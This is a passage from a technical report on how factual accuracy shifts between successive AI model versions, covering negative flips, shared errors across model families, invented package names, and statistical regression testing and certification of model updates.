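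Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed if Fisher's exact test showed a significant difference after a correction for testing many questions, and the share of right answers shifted by at least 20 percentage points. To check for false alarms, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with each question's individual answers shuffled between the two models. At least 95% of the repetitions produced no reliable changes. Unlike exchanging complete sets, this procedure tests whether ordinary variation between runs could explain the result.

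| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
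| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In every comparison, the newer version did better on some questions and worse on others. Of the three benchmarks, SuperGPQA comes closest to testing factual knowledge. After each update, the model did reliably worse on between 4% and 5% of its questions, while the average score rose. Comparing GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol shows fewer changes than adding together those from the two successive updates, because the second update reversed some of the changes from the first.

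Here too, results for a single subject can move in the opposite direction to the average. On SuperGPQA's 57 medical questions, accuracy fell from 71.3% with GPT-5.4 to 68.1% with GPT-5.5, then rose to 74.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The fall is fewer than two questions, so it doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 was worse at medical questions.

Single runs are also an unreliable way to identify which questions a new version answers worse. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Across all nine comparisons, 175 results changed from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable deteriorations. Another 26 were on questions whose success rate had barely moved, 54 were inconclusive, and eight were on questions that had reliably improved. The full 50 runs revealed 202 reliable deteriorations, so the single draws missed more than half of them.

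The exact percentages apply only to benchmarks where the models' results can still change. Xu and Wu chose the three benchmarks because results varied on many of the questions. Of 30 questions they tried from MMLU-Pro, only two had a success rate between 10% and 90% for any of the three models. Answers to an easier set of factual questions would probably change less between versions.

Some negative flips also reflect changes in formatting rather than knowledge. IFBench has a strict score and a looser one that ignores certain formatting differences. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the looser one by only 0.04. A program that requires an exact format would fail more often after this update, but a person reading the replies might notice no difference.

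The study of relevance grades covers more models, but it is less precise. Using a prompt that asks for the grade directly, Yu and colleagues found negative flips on 5.7% of all grades between Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, although overall accuracy rose. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the rate was 2.3%. The switch from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini caused negative flips on 28.0% of grades with the direct prompt, but on 11.5% with a more elaborate prompt in which the model first rates how well the text answers a list of questions. The damage from an update can therefore depend heavily on how the prompt is written.

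Yu and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and repeated the test three times, but only for the Gemini Flash models. Average accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points, so they conclude that the differences between versions are real. That is reasonable for the averages, but without a count of individual grades that changed between runs, it is unclear how many of the 2.3% would have flipped without an update.

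### A version gap that failed a retest

A large difference between two versions can disappear when someone repeats the test. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, from October 2026, gave models 30 mechanics problems that each contained an impossible value or assumption. A model that claims to have solved such a problem is making a false statement, so the researchers counted how often each model rejected the problems. The first round ran on September 29 and 30, and the second began about a day later with the same prompts and model names.

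| Model | First run | Two further runs | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 of 30 | 26 and 29 | 12 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 of 30 | none | 9 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 of 30 | 29 and 28 | 27 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 30 | none | 0 of 16 |

The formal comparison used 21 problems that the researchers added after planning the test. In the first run, Opus 5 rejected 15 of these that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the reverse happened once. In the second round the split was two to none, which is not significant. The gap between the Sonnet models remained, but Sonnet 5 attempted only ten of the added problems before a usage limit stopped it. Sonnet 5.5 rejected nine of those ten that Sonnet 5 did not reject, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.016). Excluding three attempts that ended without a reply from Sonnet 5, the split is six to none, which is too few to be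 significant (p = 0.125).

The paper does not establish whether Anthropic's service had changed or whether Opus 5 varies more than its first three runs suggested. Opus 5 had rejected 87% of the problems across those three runs. If each problem had an independent 87% chance of rejection, nearly all runs would produce between 22 and 30 rejections, and a drop to 12 would be practically impossible. Something must have affected many answers at once, and reruns made within a day or two may not reveal it. A comparison of versions therefore needs reruns of both models on several dates.

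The reply format also affected the answers. The original prompt let the models answer "solved" or "cannot solve". When the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both rejected all 30 impossible problems. But Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the valid versions of the same problems, 19 instead of 24.

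## Do new versions inherit the false answers of older ones?

Two versions of a model can have the same error rate but miss different questions, and they can miss the same questions but give different false answers. Error rates, missed questions and false answers therefore need separate comparisons.

### Error rates from one release to the next

Error rates are comparable between releases only if the questions and grading stay the same. Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card, which often includes figures for a few older models. Figures from different cards may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in its section on safety tests, that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards.

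OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) contains a well-known case of a newer model doing worse. It compares o3 and o4-mini with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, which asks for public facts about people. The card gives the shares of right and wrong answers. The "neither" columns show the remainder, assuming both figures are shares of all questions.

| Model | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Neither | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Neither |
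|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave twice as many wrong answers as o1, but also more right ones. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, but says the cause needs more research. According to the table, o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. The difference of 29 percentage points consists of 12 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. All the additional errors could be on questions that o1 had declined, so the doubling doesn't show that o3 had lost any facts. o3 was also wrong more often when it did answer (36%, compared with 25% for o1), but the questions that o1 declined were probably harder. OpenAI had expected o4-mini's poor result because smaller models know less.

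The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has a longer series of results from its benchmark AA-Omniscience, which started in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions from six fields, including law and health. The main score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored slightly above 0, with Claude Opus 4.1 in first place.

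In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined, rather than by the number of all questions. If both models had answered 55% of the questions correctly (an invented figure), wrong answers would have fallen from 41% to 23% of all questions.

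*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, says that software writes the questions from reliable sources, which makes them easy to renew. However, scores from before and after a renewal are not directly comparable. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Most models then scored lower, which the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to this change and not to any decline in the models. Claude Opus 5.5 still scores 48 on the harder set, so it is far ahead of Opus 4.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

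### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two versions with low error rates could still miss the same questions, but some overlap arises by chance. If two models each miss 30% of the questions independently, they will both miss the same 9% of all questions, like two runs of model B. Each model then shares 30% of its errors with the other, even though neither inherited any errors.

Some studies instead report Jaccard similarity, the measure of overlap that Simhi and colleagues used. It is the number of questions both models miss divided by the number that at least one misses. In this example, at least one model misses 51% of the questions (30 + 30 − 9), so the overlap is 9/51, or about 18%.

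Differences in difficulty raise these figures. Suppose that half the questions are easy and neither model ever misses them, while each model has an independent 60% chance of missing each of the others. Both still miss 30% overall, but now they share 18% of all questions and 60% of each one's errors, and the Jaccard overlap is 43%. In general,

share missed by both = p̄ × q̄ + Cov(pᵢ, qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' error rates on question i, and p̄ and q̄ are their averages. The covariance is positive whenever the models tend to find the same questions hard, whatever the reason.

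The overlap between versions also has an upper limit, because two runs of the same model don't miss exactly the same questions. The imaginary model C always misses 20 of 100 questions and misses another 20 half the time. In two runs, it will miss about 25 questions both times and 35 at least once, an overlap of 71%. For model B, the overlap between two runs is only 18%. The overlap between versions is therefore easiest to interpret when compared with the overlap between two runs of the old version.

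### Overlap within model families

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, gave 827 factual questions in Arabic to 17 models and had people mark the false answers. The table shows the overlap in false answers for four pairs of models from the same developer. The last column shows the overlap expected by chance from the two models' error rates if all questions were equally hard.

| Pair | Questions missed by each | Overlap | By chance |
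|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 55% and 58% | 65.8% | 39% |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 65% and 53% | 66.8% | 41% |
| Qwen3 80B and 235B | 61% and 59% | 69.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | 33% and 36% | 61.6% | 21% |

The Claude pair has the lowest overlap of the four but exceeds chance by the most. Sonnet also missed about 79% of the questions that Opus missed, compared with 36% expected by chance. All four overlaps are close to the 71% that model C would have with itself. Alansari and Luqman conclude that models from the same family tend to fail on similar questions, and that adding reasoning barely changed which questions Grok missed.

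But the way the benchmark was built inflates the overlap. From 1,153 candidate questions, Alansari and Luqman kept only the 327 on which at least three of the same 17 models had given a false answer. This removed the questions that only one or two models had missed, and so much of the disagreement between models. They then wrote 500 new questions of the kinds that had misled the models. The pairs are also related models of different sizes or types, not an old version and its direct replacement. Because each model answered each question only once, the study can't compare these overlaps with those between reruns of the same model.

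Comparisons across families are even harder to interpret. GPT-5 had the lowest overlap with most other models, often below 35%, which Alansari and Luqman take as a sign that its errors are more distinct. But GPT-5 missed only 25% of the questions, while DeepSeek R1 missed 58%, so their overlap would be just 44% even if R1 had missed every question GPT-5 missed. An overlap of 35% would mean that R1 shared 85% of GPT-5's errors. The low figures may therefore reflect GPT-5's lower error rate more than any difference in the kind of question it misses.

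The error rates in this study also don't fall steadily with each release. GPT-4o gave false answers to 41% of the questions, o3 to 80% and GPT-5 to 25%. The figure for o3 is odd, because o4-mini's error rate was only 46% here, yet it did much worse than o3 on SimpleQA. Something in the set-up, such as the instruction to answer briefly, may have affected o3 in particular.

### Do models choose the same wrong answer?

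Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had missed. Counting only these questions separates agreement on the false answer from agreement on which questions are hard. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among three wrong options. Among 349 models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

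Unrelated test-takers will agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If they choose three wrong options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, two of them will agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), compared with one third of the time if they chose at random. Free-form questions produce less agreement. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a Llama model consistently made the same error on fewer than one in ten of the questions on which a Qwen model made a self-consistent error.

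A statistical model of the leaderboard results estimates how much more models agree when they are related. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with another 8. On HELM, sharing a developer was associated with only 2 points more, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two models of average accuracy. Most of the agreement therefore also exists between models from different companies, and on HELM it increases with accuracy. Errors in the answer key could contribute to this increase. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same error, and accurate models will do this more often.

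Some pairs of models agree far more than the average for their family. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. The vision model is based on the older text model, so it probably inherited these errors directly. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that links them.

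Shared errors can also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, because a false answer counted as correct when both models gave it. A developer who uses an older version to grade a new one could miss inherited errors for the same reason.

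### Invented package names in 2024 and 2026

Names of nonexistent packages are a better test of exact repetition than multiple-choice options, because a model can invent almost any name. In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. This surprised the researchers, because many of the models belonged to the same families (three GPT, four CodeLlama and three DeepSeek), and models in a family presumably share training data.

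The result is evidence against new models inheriting older models' errors wholesale, but some errors may still persist. The comparison counts each distinct name once, whether a model produced it once or hundreds of times. Names from a single random draw will usually appear in only one model, and in the rerun test many didn't return even in the same model. Spracklen and colleagues released their full list of names only to verified researchers on request, to prevent misuse, so it is harder for others to check which names survive in newer models.

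Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, out of 2,282 distinct nonexistent names (less than 5%). The paper's counts imply that they account for about 42% of all the times a model named a nonexistent package (2,699 of 6,363). Users can therefore encounter the shared names often even if most of the distinct names are specific to a few models.

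Belonging to the same family made little difference to how many invented names two models shared. The average overlap between two models' lists of invented names was 22%. The two Claude models had one of the lowest overlaps, at 18%, and DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 34%. The lists pool all prompts, so two models may have invented the same name in reply to different questions. Churilov also took only one sample per prompt, so the study can't show whether a model would repeat a name on a rerun. With more samples, some names that only one model invented might turn up in others.

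The overall rates resemble those of the best commercial models in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 3.6% and the commercial average was 5.2%. But the two studies collected the names differently. Spracklen and colleagues asked the models which packages their code needed, while Churilov extracted names from the code and its installation commands. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates for the same experiment, 4.6% to 6.1%, and 127 shared names. In version 4, from November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live repositories and stopped counting correct import statements as errors, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

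In 2024, the models invented packages more often in JavaScript than in Python (21.3% against 15.8%), but in 2026 all five models did so more often in Python. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned JavaScript's naming conventions better than Python's, which are more varied.

### Why different models share errors

Two models may miss the same question because it is hard, but difficulty alone rarely explains why they give the same arbitrary answer. If they guess an unknown birthday at random, for example, they will seldom name the same wrong date. A successor that keeps giving its predecessor's wrong date must have some other connection to that model. Package names are less arbitrary than dates. More than half of the 104 shared names differ by one character from a real package's name, and others follow a naming pattern that the models extended too far. Two unrelated models could produce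 such names independently.

Shared training text is a second explanation. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that every model developer collects these tutorials from the same websites. Researchers could test this on an open model with public training data by searching the data for the false answer and checking whether removing it removes the error. Spracklen and colleagues tested a related idea, that invented names come from deleted packages, but only 133 of 76,489 invented Python names (0.17%) did. Confusion between programming languages was a more common source, since 8.7% of the names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

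A new model may also learn errors from an older model's output, either because its developer trains it on that output or because the output has spread across the web. If so, the false answer should be missing from texts written before the older model's release. To test this directly, researchers could teach one model a set of made-up birthdays, then train two copies of a second model on the same data, adding the first model's answers for only one copy. If only that copy repeated the made-up dates, the dates must have come from the first model's output.

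The correlations measured so far can't show whether models give the same wrong answers because of common data, copied output or common parameters. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) used patterns of shared wrong answers to sort models into related groups, but any of these causes could make two models similar. Churilov draws no conclusion about whether data passed between DeepSeek and OpenAI, despite the high overlap between their models.

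To test an actual update, an evaluator could ask the old version, the new version and an unrelated model of similar accuracy the same open questions many times each. Suppose that when two sets of runs both get a question wrong, they give the same false answer 80% of the time if both sets come from the old version, 50% if one comes from the old version and one from the new, and 10% if one comes from the old version and one from the unrelated model. Question difficulty or widely shared web text would not easily explain the gap between 10% and 50%. The gap could come from the developer's own training data, the old model's output or reused parameters, and only the developer could easily find out which.

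## How should a changing model be regression-tested?

Anyone who builds on a model wants to find a new version's false answers before users do. Software developers use regression tests for this, rerunning a fixed set of checks after every change to see whether something that worked has broken. For a program that calculates sales tax, one check might be that a price of $100 and a rate of 8% give $8.00. If the program returns $8.64 after a change, the developer looks for the cause in the log of recent changes.

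Regression testing assumes that each input has one correct output, that an unchanged program always gives the same result, and that developers can see what has changed. Hosted language models break all three assumptions. A model can state the same fact in many ways, so a person or a judge model has to grade the reply. If an error appears only on some runs, the model can fail a check on one run and pass it on the next. The provider may also change the system behind a fixed name without announcing it.

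Developers call a test with inconsistent results flaky, and they often rerun it until it passes. Doing this with factual questions would hide the errors. A model with a 30% error rate on a question gives at least one right answer in three tries 97% of the time.

### Testing groups of questions

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested how well five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 labelled online texts as toxic or harmless, using four prompts and two datasets. It treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 comparisons, and 10.9% of labels changed from right to wrong. If each such change counted as a failed test, hardly any update would pass, but overall accuracy is too coarse to show what went wrong. The paper therefore recommends testing slices, which are groups of similar cases, and counting a test as failed only if a slice's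 score falls by more than a set amount.

One of their own results shows why slices help. Between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, average accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on a dataset where 57% of the texts were harmless and rose by 12 on one where 96% were. A model that called fewer texts toxic would produce this pattern without getting better or worse at telling toxic texts from harmless ones. Separate scores for toxic and harmless texts would reveal such a shift.

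The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. When one GPT-3.5 snapshot replaced another, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. A developer should therefore test a new version with the old prompt and, if it does badly, with a revised one.

Few developers seem to test systematically for regressions when a model changes. Magalhaes, Santos and Stuart-Verner (2025), in *Testing the Untestable?*, read reports by 99 students who had built applications on language models, and found that the students mainly explored by hand, wrote unit tests and repeatedly adjusted their prompts. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 5,139 public code changes that appeared to replace a model or interface its provider was withdrawing. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mention an evaluation or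 regression suite, although some developers may have tested without mentioning it.

### A procedure

The following steps adapt regression testing to factual errors:

1. Pin a snapshot by using its exact name instead of an alias.
2. Record the model name, date, full prompt, settings, tools and judge, and save every reply.
3. Build a set of questions with checked answers, sorted by topic and by how much harm a false answer could do. Keep known stable errors on a separate list.
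4. Run the old version several times to measure how much its answers vary without an update.
5. Run the old and new versions during the same period, alternating between them.
6. Compare the two versions question by question.
7. Look at each topic separately, allowing for the number of topics.
8. Keep some questions hidden from the people who adjust the prompt, and use them only for the final check.
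9. Repeat the test on a schedule, and after any change to the model, the prompt or the documents it searches.

Pinning the exact model version matters because an alias can switch to a new version before anyone has tested it. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes this for Gemini's auto-updated aliases. Even researchers often omit the exact version from their papers. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 92% of 286 papers named the model they used, but only 16% gave its exact version.

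A saved setting may also stop working. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 21, 2026 API version rejects the temperature setting for every model, so developers using that version can't repeat an earlier test at temperature 0.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen question set of important cases and past failures. The aim is to catch new factual errors, not to enforce identical wording. However, a set of only past failures would make any new version look good. Model C, for example, fails about 30 questions in one run, but will get about five of those right on the next run without any update. The set also needs questions that the old version usually gets right, because only those can show what an update has broken.

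The test set should also cover behaviour that the prompt doesn't request. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. Models often met a requirement that the prompt left out, but an update was then almost twice as likely to reduce compliance by more than 20% as when the prompt stated the requirement. If a developer relies on a model to answer "I don't know" without having prompted it to, the next version may guess instead.

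Testing both versions during the same period keeps other changes from looking like effects of the update. Xu and Wu tested the GPT models one at a time over two weeks in July and August 2026, so a change in OpenAI's service between tests would have looked like a difference between versions.

The paired test described earlier works for comparing the two versions' average scores. A bootstrap, which the job site Indeed recommends on its engineering blog, also works for other measures. A program draws questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps all the runs of both versions for each question drawn and recalculates the gap between the versions. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval.

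Indeed also simulated an evaluator who first reduces each question's runs to a majority vote. The simulated model was right 70% of the time, but with five runs per question, almost none of the 95% intervals contained that figure. A majority vote is right more often than a single answer, so it overstates the accuracy that a user gets by asking once.

The hidden questions guard against overfitting. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best prompt will score about 2.8 points above average, but this lead will disappear on new questions.

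### A release decision

Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its test set contains 1,000 ordinary questions, 50 on each of 20 topics, and 40 critical questions on matters such as maximum doses. Before testing a new version, the chain sets two rules:

- Overall, the new version may be at most one percentage point less accurate than the old one. The whole 95% interval for the difference must lie above −1 point.
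- On the critical questions, the new version must give no false answers in 60 runs of each question.

Both versions answer each of the 1,000 ordinary questions five times. The old version is right 82% of the time and the new one 83%. The differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 22 points, so the standard error of the average difference is 22/√1,000, or 0.7 points. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points, and the new version passes.

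The gain isn't statistically significant, but the rule requires only evidence that the new version is not much worse. This is stricter than requiring no significant decline, since a test with too few questions can fail to detect a real one. With 100 questions and the same results, the interval would run from −3.3 to 5.3 points, and the new version would fail.

The second rule needs 60 runs because a few runs without an error prove little. A model with a 5% error rate on a question would pass all 60 only 4.6% of the time.

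In the test, 38 of the 40 critical questions produce no false answers. One produces 14 in 60 runs, so the chain can't release the new version until it corrects this error, perhaps by adding the right dose to the prompt. The other produces one false answer, but even if the model had an error rate of only 0.1% on every critical question, the 2,400 runs would produce at least one false answer 91% of the time.

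The chain could therefore allow a second batch of 60 runs after a single false answer, and require that batch to contain no false answers. This raises the chance of accepting a question with a 5% error rate only from 4.6% to 5.3%. The chain has to adopt this exception before it sees the results, or it could keep adding runs until the question passes.

Some proposals set separate limits for different risks without calculating how reliable the test is. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every structured reply correctly and commit no security violations. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. They ran each of the trial's 25 prompts only three to five times, which is too few to confirm that a failure is rare.

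### False alarms across 20 topics

The pharmacy chain also wants to know whether the new version is worse on any of the 20 topics. If it tests each topic for a decline at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed. If the topics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Comparing scores without a statistical test is even worse. *CASPER* (2026), which proposes a way to choose tests after a change, defines a regression test as failed when at least one slice scores below a threshold, such as the previous version's score. If two versions are equally good, each slice has roughly a 50% chance of scoring lower than before. With 20 slices, an equally good version would pass only about once in a million tests.

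The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 20 topics. A decline then counts only if its p-value is at most 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But the correction also makes the test miss more real declines. With 50 questions per topic and the same standard deviation as before, the test would detect a true 8-point decline 82% of the time without the correction, but only 41% with it.

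Xu and Wu used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 5%/20, the second with 2 × 5%/20 and so on. It then flags the largest p-value within its limit and all smaller ones.

Suppose four of the pharmacy's topics have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.030 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.1. Without a correction, the test flags all four. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first two, which are below their limits of 0.0025 and 0.005, but not the next two, which are above their limits of 0.0075 and 0.010. Bonferroni flags only the first.

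Testing again with new questions is often a better solution. The chain writes 50 new questions for each of the four suspicious topics and counts a decline only if it appears again at the 5% level. An unchanged topic would fail both tests 0.25% of the time, the same as with Bonferroni, but the chance of detecting a true 8-point decline rises from 41% to 68%. Rerunning the original questions wouldn't be enough, because the decline may be limited to those questions.

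If only one topic, drug interactions, declines again, the chain can keep the old version for that topic or change the prompt and retest. It shouldn't apply these corrections to the critical questions, since missing a dangerous error there is worse than investigating a false alarm.

Exploratory comparisons need less formality. In one comparison of prompts, Indeed calculated ten confidence intervals and treated them as descriptions rather than formal tests. That is reasonable when someone is looking for topics to investigate, but not when they are using the intervals to decide on a release.

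### Predicting which answers will flip

A regression test covers only the questions it includes. Sheng and Lu therefore looked for signals that could flag a likely negative flip on any question while the new version is in use. They studied six updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters, five between comparable versions and one large step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. In one negative flip, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 answered "howler monkey".

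They compared several signals, including these three:

- Confidence is the probability that the new version gives its chosen option. For a longer answer, it is the average log-probability of the tokens.
- Likelihood drift compares how probable the two versions find the same answer. For an answer by the new version, it is the average of ln p_new − ln p_old over all tokens.
- Token-level divergence compares the two versions' probabilities for all likely next tokens, using the formula Σ p ln(p/q), and averages the result over the answer.

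If the tokens of a new answer have an average log-probability of −0.2 under the new version and −0.9 under the old one, the likelihood drift is 0.7. The update has made that answer much more likely.

Sheng and Lu tested whether the other signals improved on the new version's confidence, using only questions the old version had answered correctly. No signal was best on all six benchmarks.

| Task | Benchmarks | Signals that worked best |
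|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, GPQA | confidence |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | usually confidence |
| Harder mathematics | MATH | likelihood drift and divergence improved on confidence in three of the five comparable updates |
| Programming | HumanEval, MBPP | likelihood drift and divergence helped most often, but not in every update |

One possible reason is that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single choice, so the probability of that choice contains most of the useful information. A long solution can contain a mistake even if it is fluent and probable throughout. But Sheng and Lu didn't test this explanation, and each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval. Combining signals rarely did better than using the best single one.

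In actual use, nobody knows whether the old version would have been right, which makes confidence much less useful. On MMLU-Pro, its AUROC falls from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Low confidence probably also flags many questions that both versions get wrong, which the old version can't help with.

### Falling back on the old version

Sheng and Lu then tested a fallback that sends the 10% of questions with the highest predicted risk to the old version. This corrects some negative flips but also discards some of the new version's right answers. It clearly raised accuracy on only one of the three combinations of update and benchmark they tried.

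In the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, falling back to the old version on some problems raised HumanEval accuracy by 1.8 points. The reported percentages imply that the system sent 16 of the 164 problems to the old version, which corrected five of the 17 negative flips (problems that only the old version had solved) but lost two right answers, for a net gain of three problems. In a Llama update, the fallback caught 31% of the negative flips on MBPP but brought no net gain. In a Qwen update, it caught 27% on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

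Sheng and Lu selected the signals for these tests after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose a signal using separate data, and it might not perform as well. The best signals also require both versions to process every question. In the Gemma case, the old version had to write its own answer before the system could calculate the risk.

The method also requires access to the models' internals. Computing likelihood drift and divergence requires the probabilities that both versions assign to given tokens, and some of the other signals use internal activity. Users of closed commercial models don't have this access. They can still send questions on topics that failed the regression test to the old version, but only until the provider withdraws it.

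### When the provider withdraws the old version

Pinning fixes a model's weights and configuration, but changes to the surrounding systems can still affect its answers. Anthropic considers such changes the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. Pinning also lasts only as long as the provider keeps the model available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests made after retirement return an error. For example, it announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and withdrew the model on November 30.

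OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It makes exceptions for safety or compliance concerns. Its list of upcoming retirements shows notice for GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, and shutdown on January 14, 2027, only three months later. The list doesn't give a reason.

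In the code changes that Kim studied, an estimated 82% of model replacements came after the old model's shutdown date. Not all of these applications had broken. Among the late replacements that human coders checked, 40% were repairs to a working product, while 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure. The study misses developers who switched early without naming the old model in their message, so it may overstate the share of late replacements.

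Longer notice went with fewer late replacements, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. About 13% of replacements were late for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, compared with 79% to 97% for Anthropic models with about two months. However, developers had to write new code to replace the Assistants interface, which may have made them plan earlier. For an OpenAI vision model with six months' notice, 97% of replacements were late. Across 13 retirements, the link between notice and lateness was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

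A withdrawn model can also cause false answers. In about 8% of the replacements that the coders confirmed, the application had failed silently because its code caught the error and returned something else. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. A scheduled regression test would catch this quickly, since the same answer would appear for every breed.

Before the old version is shut down, developers can save its replies from several runs of each question. They can then compare later models with it on the same questions and regrade all the replies if the judge changes. They can't ask the old version new questions after the shutdown, so they have to collect a second set of replies on suspicious topics before then. Software can quickly collect the 12,400 replies that the pharmacy's main test needs from the two versions together, but people need time to write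 new questions and check the answers.

The test set should not depend on the provider either. OpenAI has scheduled its evaluation tools to close on November 30, 2026. In some cases, it offers dedicated capacity so customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point, but doesn't currently offer them to customers. With an open model, developers can keep a copy of the weights and run the old version as long as they have suitable hardware.

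## Can factual reliability be certified, and for how long?

A company can run its own regression tests, but its customers, insurers or regulators may want an outside party to certify how often its model gives false answers. Suppose a testing company certifies, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot of the pharmacy chain described earlier answers fewer than 0.1% of questions falsely. That figure means little unless the certificate also specifies which questions it covers, which system answered them, and when.

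The population of questions matters because error rates vary widely between question sets. OpenAI's o3, for example, was wrong far more often on SimpleQA than on PersonQA. For the pharmacy, the best sample is a random draw from the questions its customers ask. Even then, the overall error rate can be low when errors on a small group of dangerous questions are common. If 1% of the questions concern overdoses and the chatbot gets a tenth of those wrong, they add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate, so such questions need a separate limit. The certificate should also give the share of questions that the chatbot declines, since a chatbot that always replies "I don't know" never makes a false statement.

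The system includes the model snapshot, the settings, the system prompt and any documents the chatbot searches, because changing any of these can change the answers.

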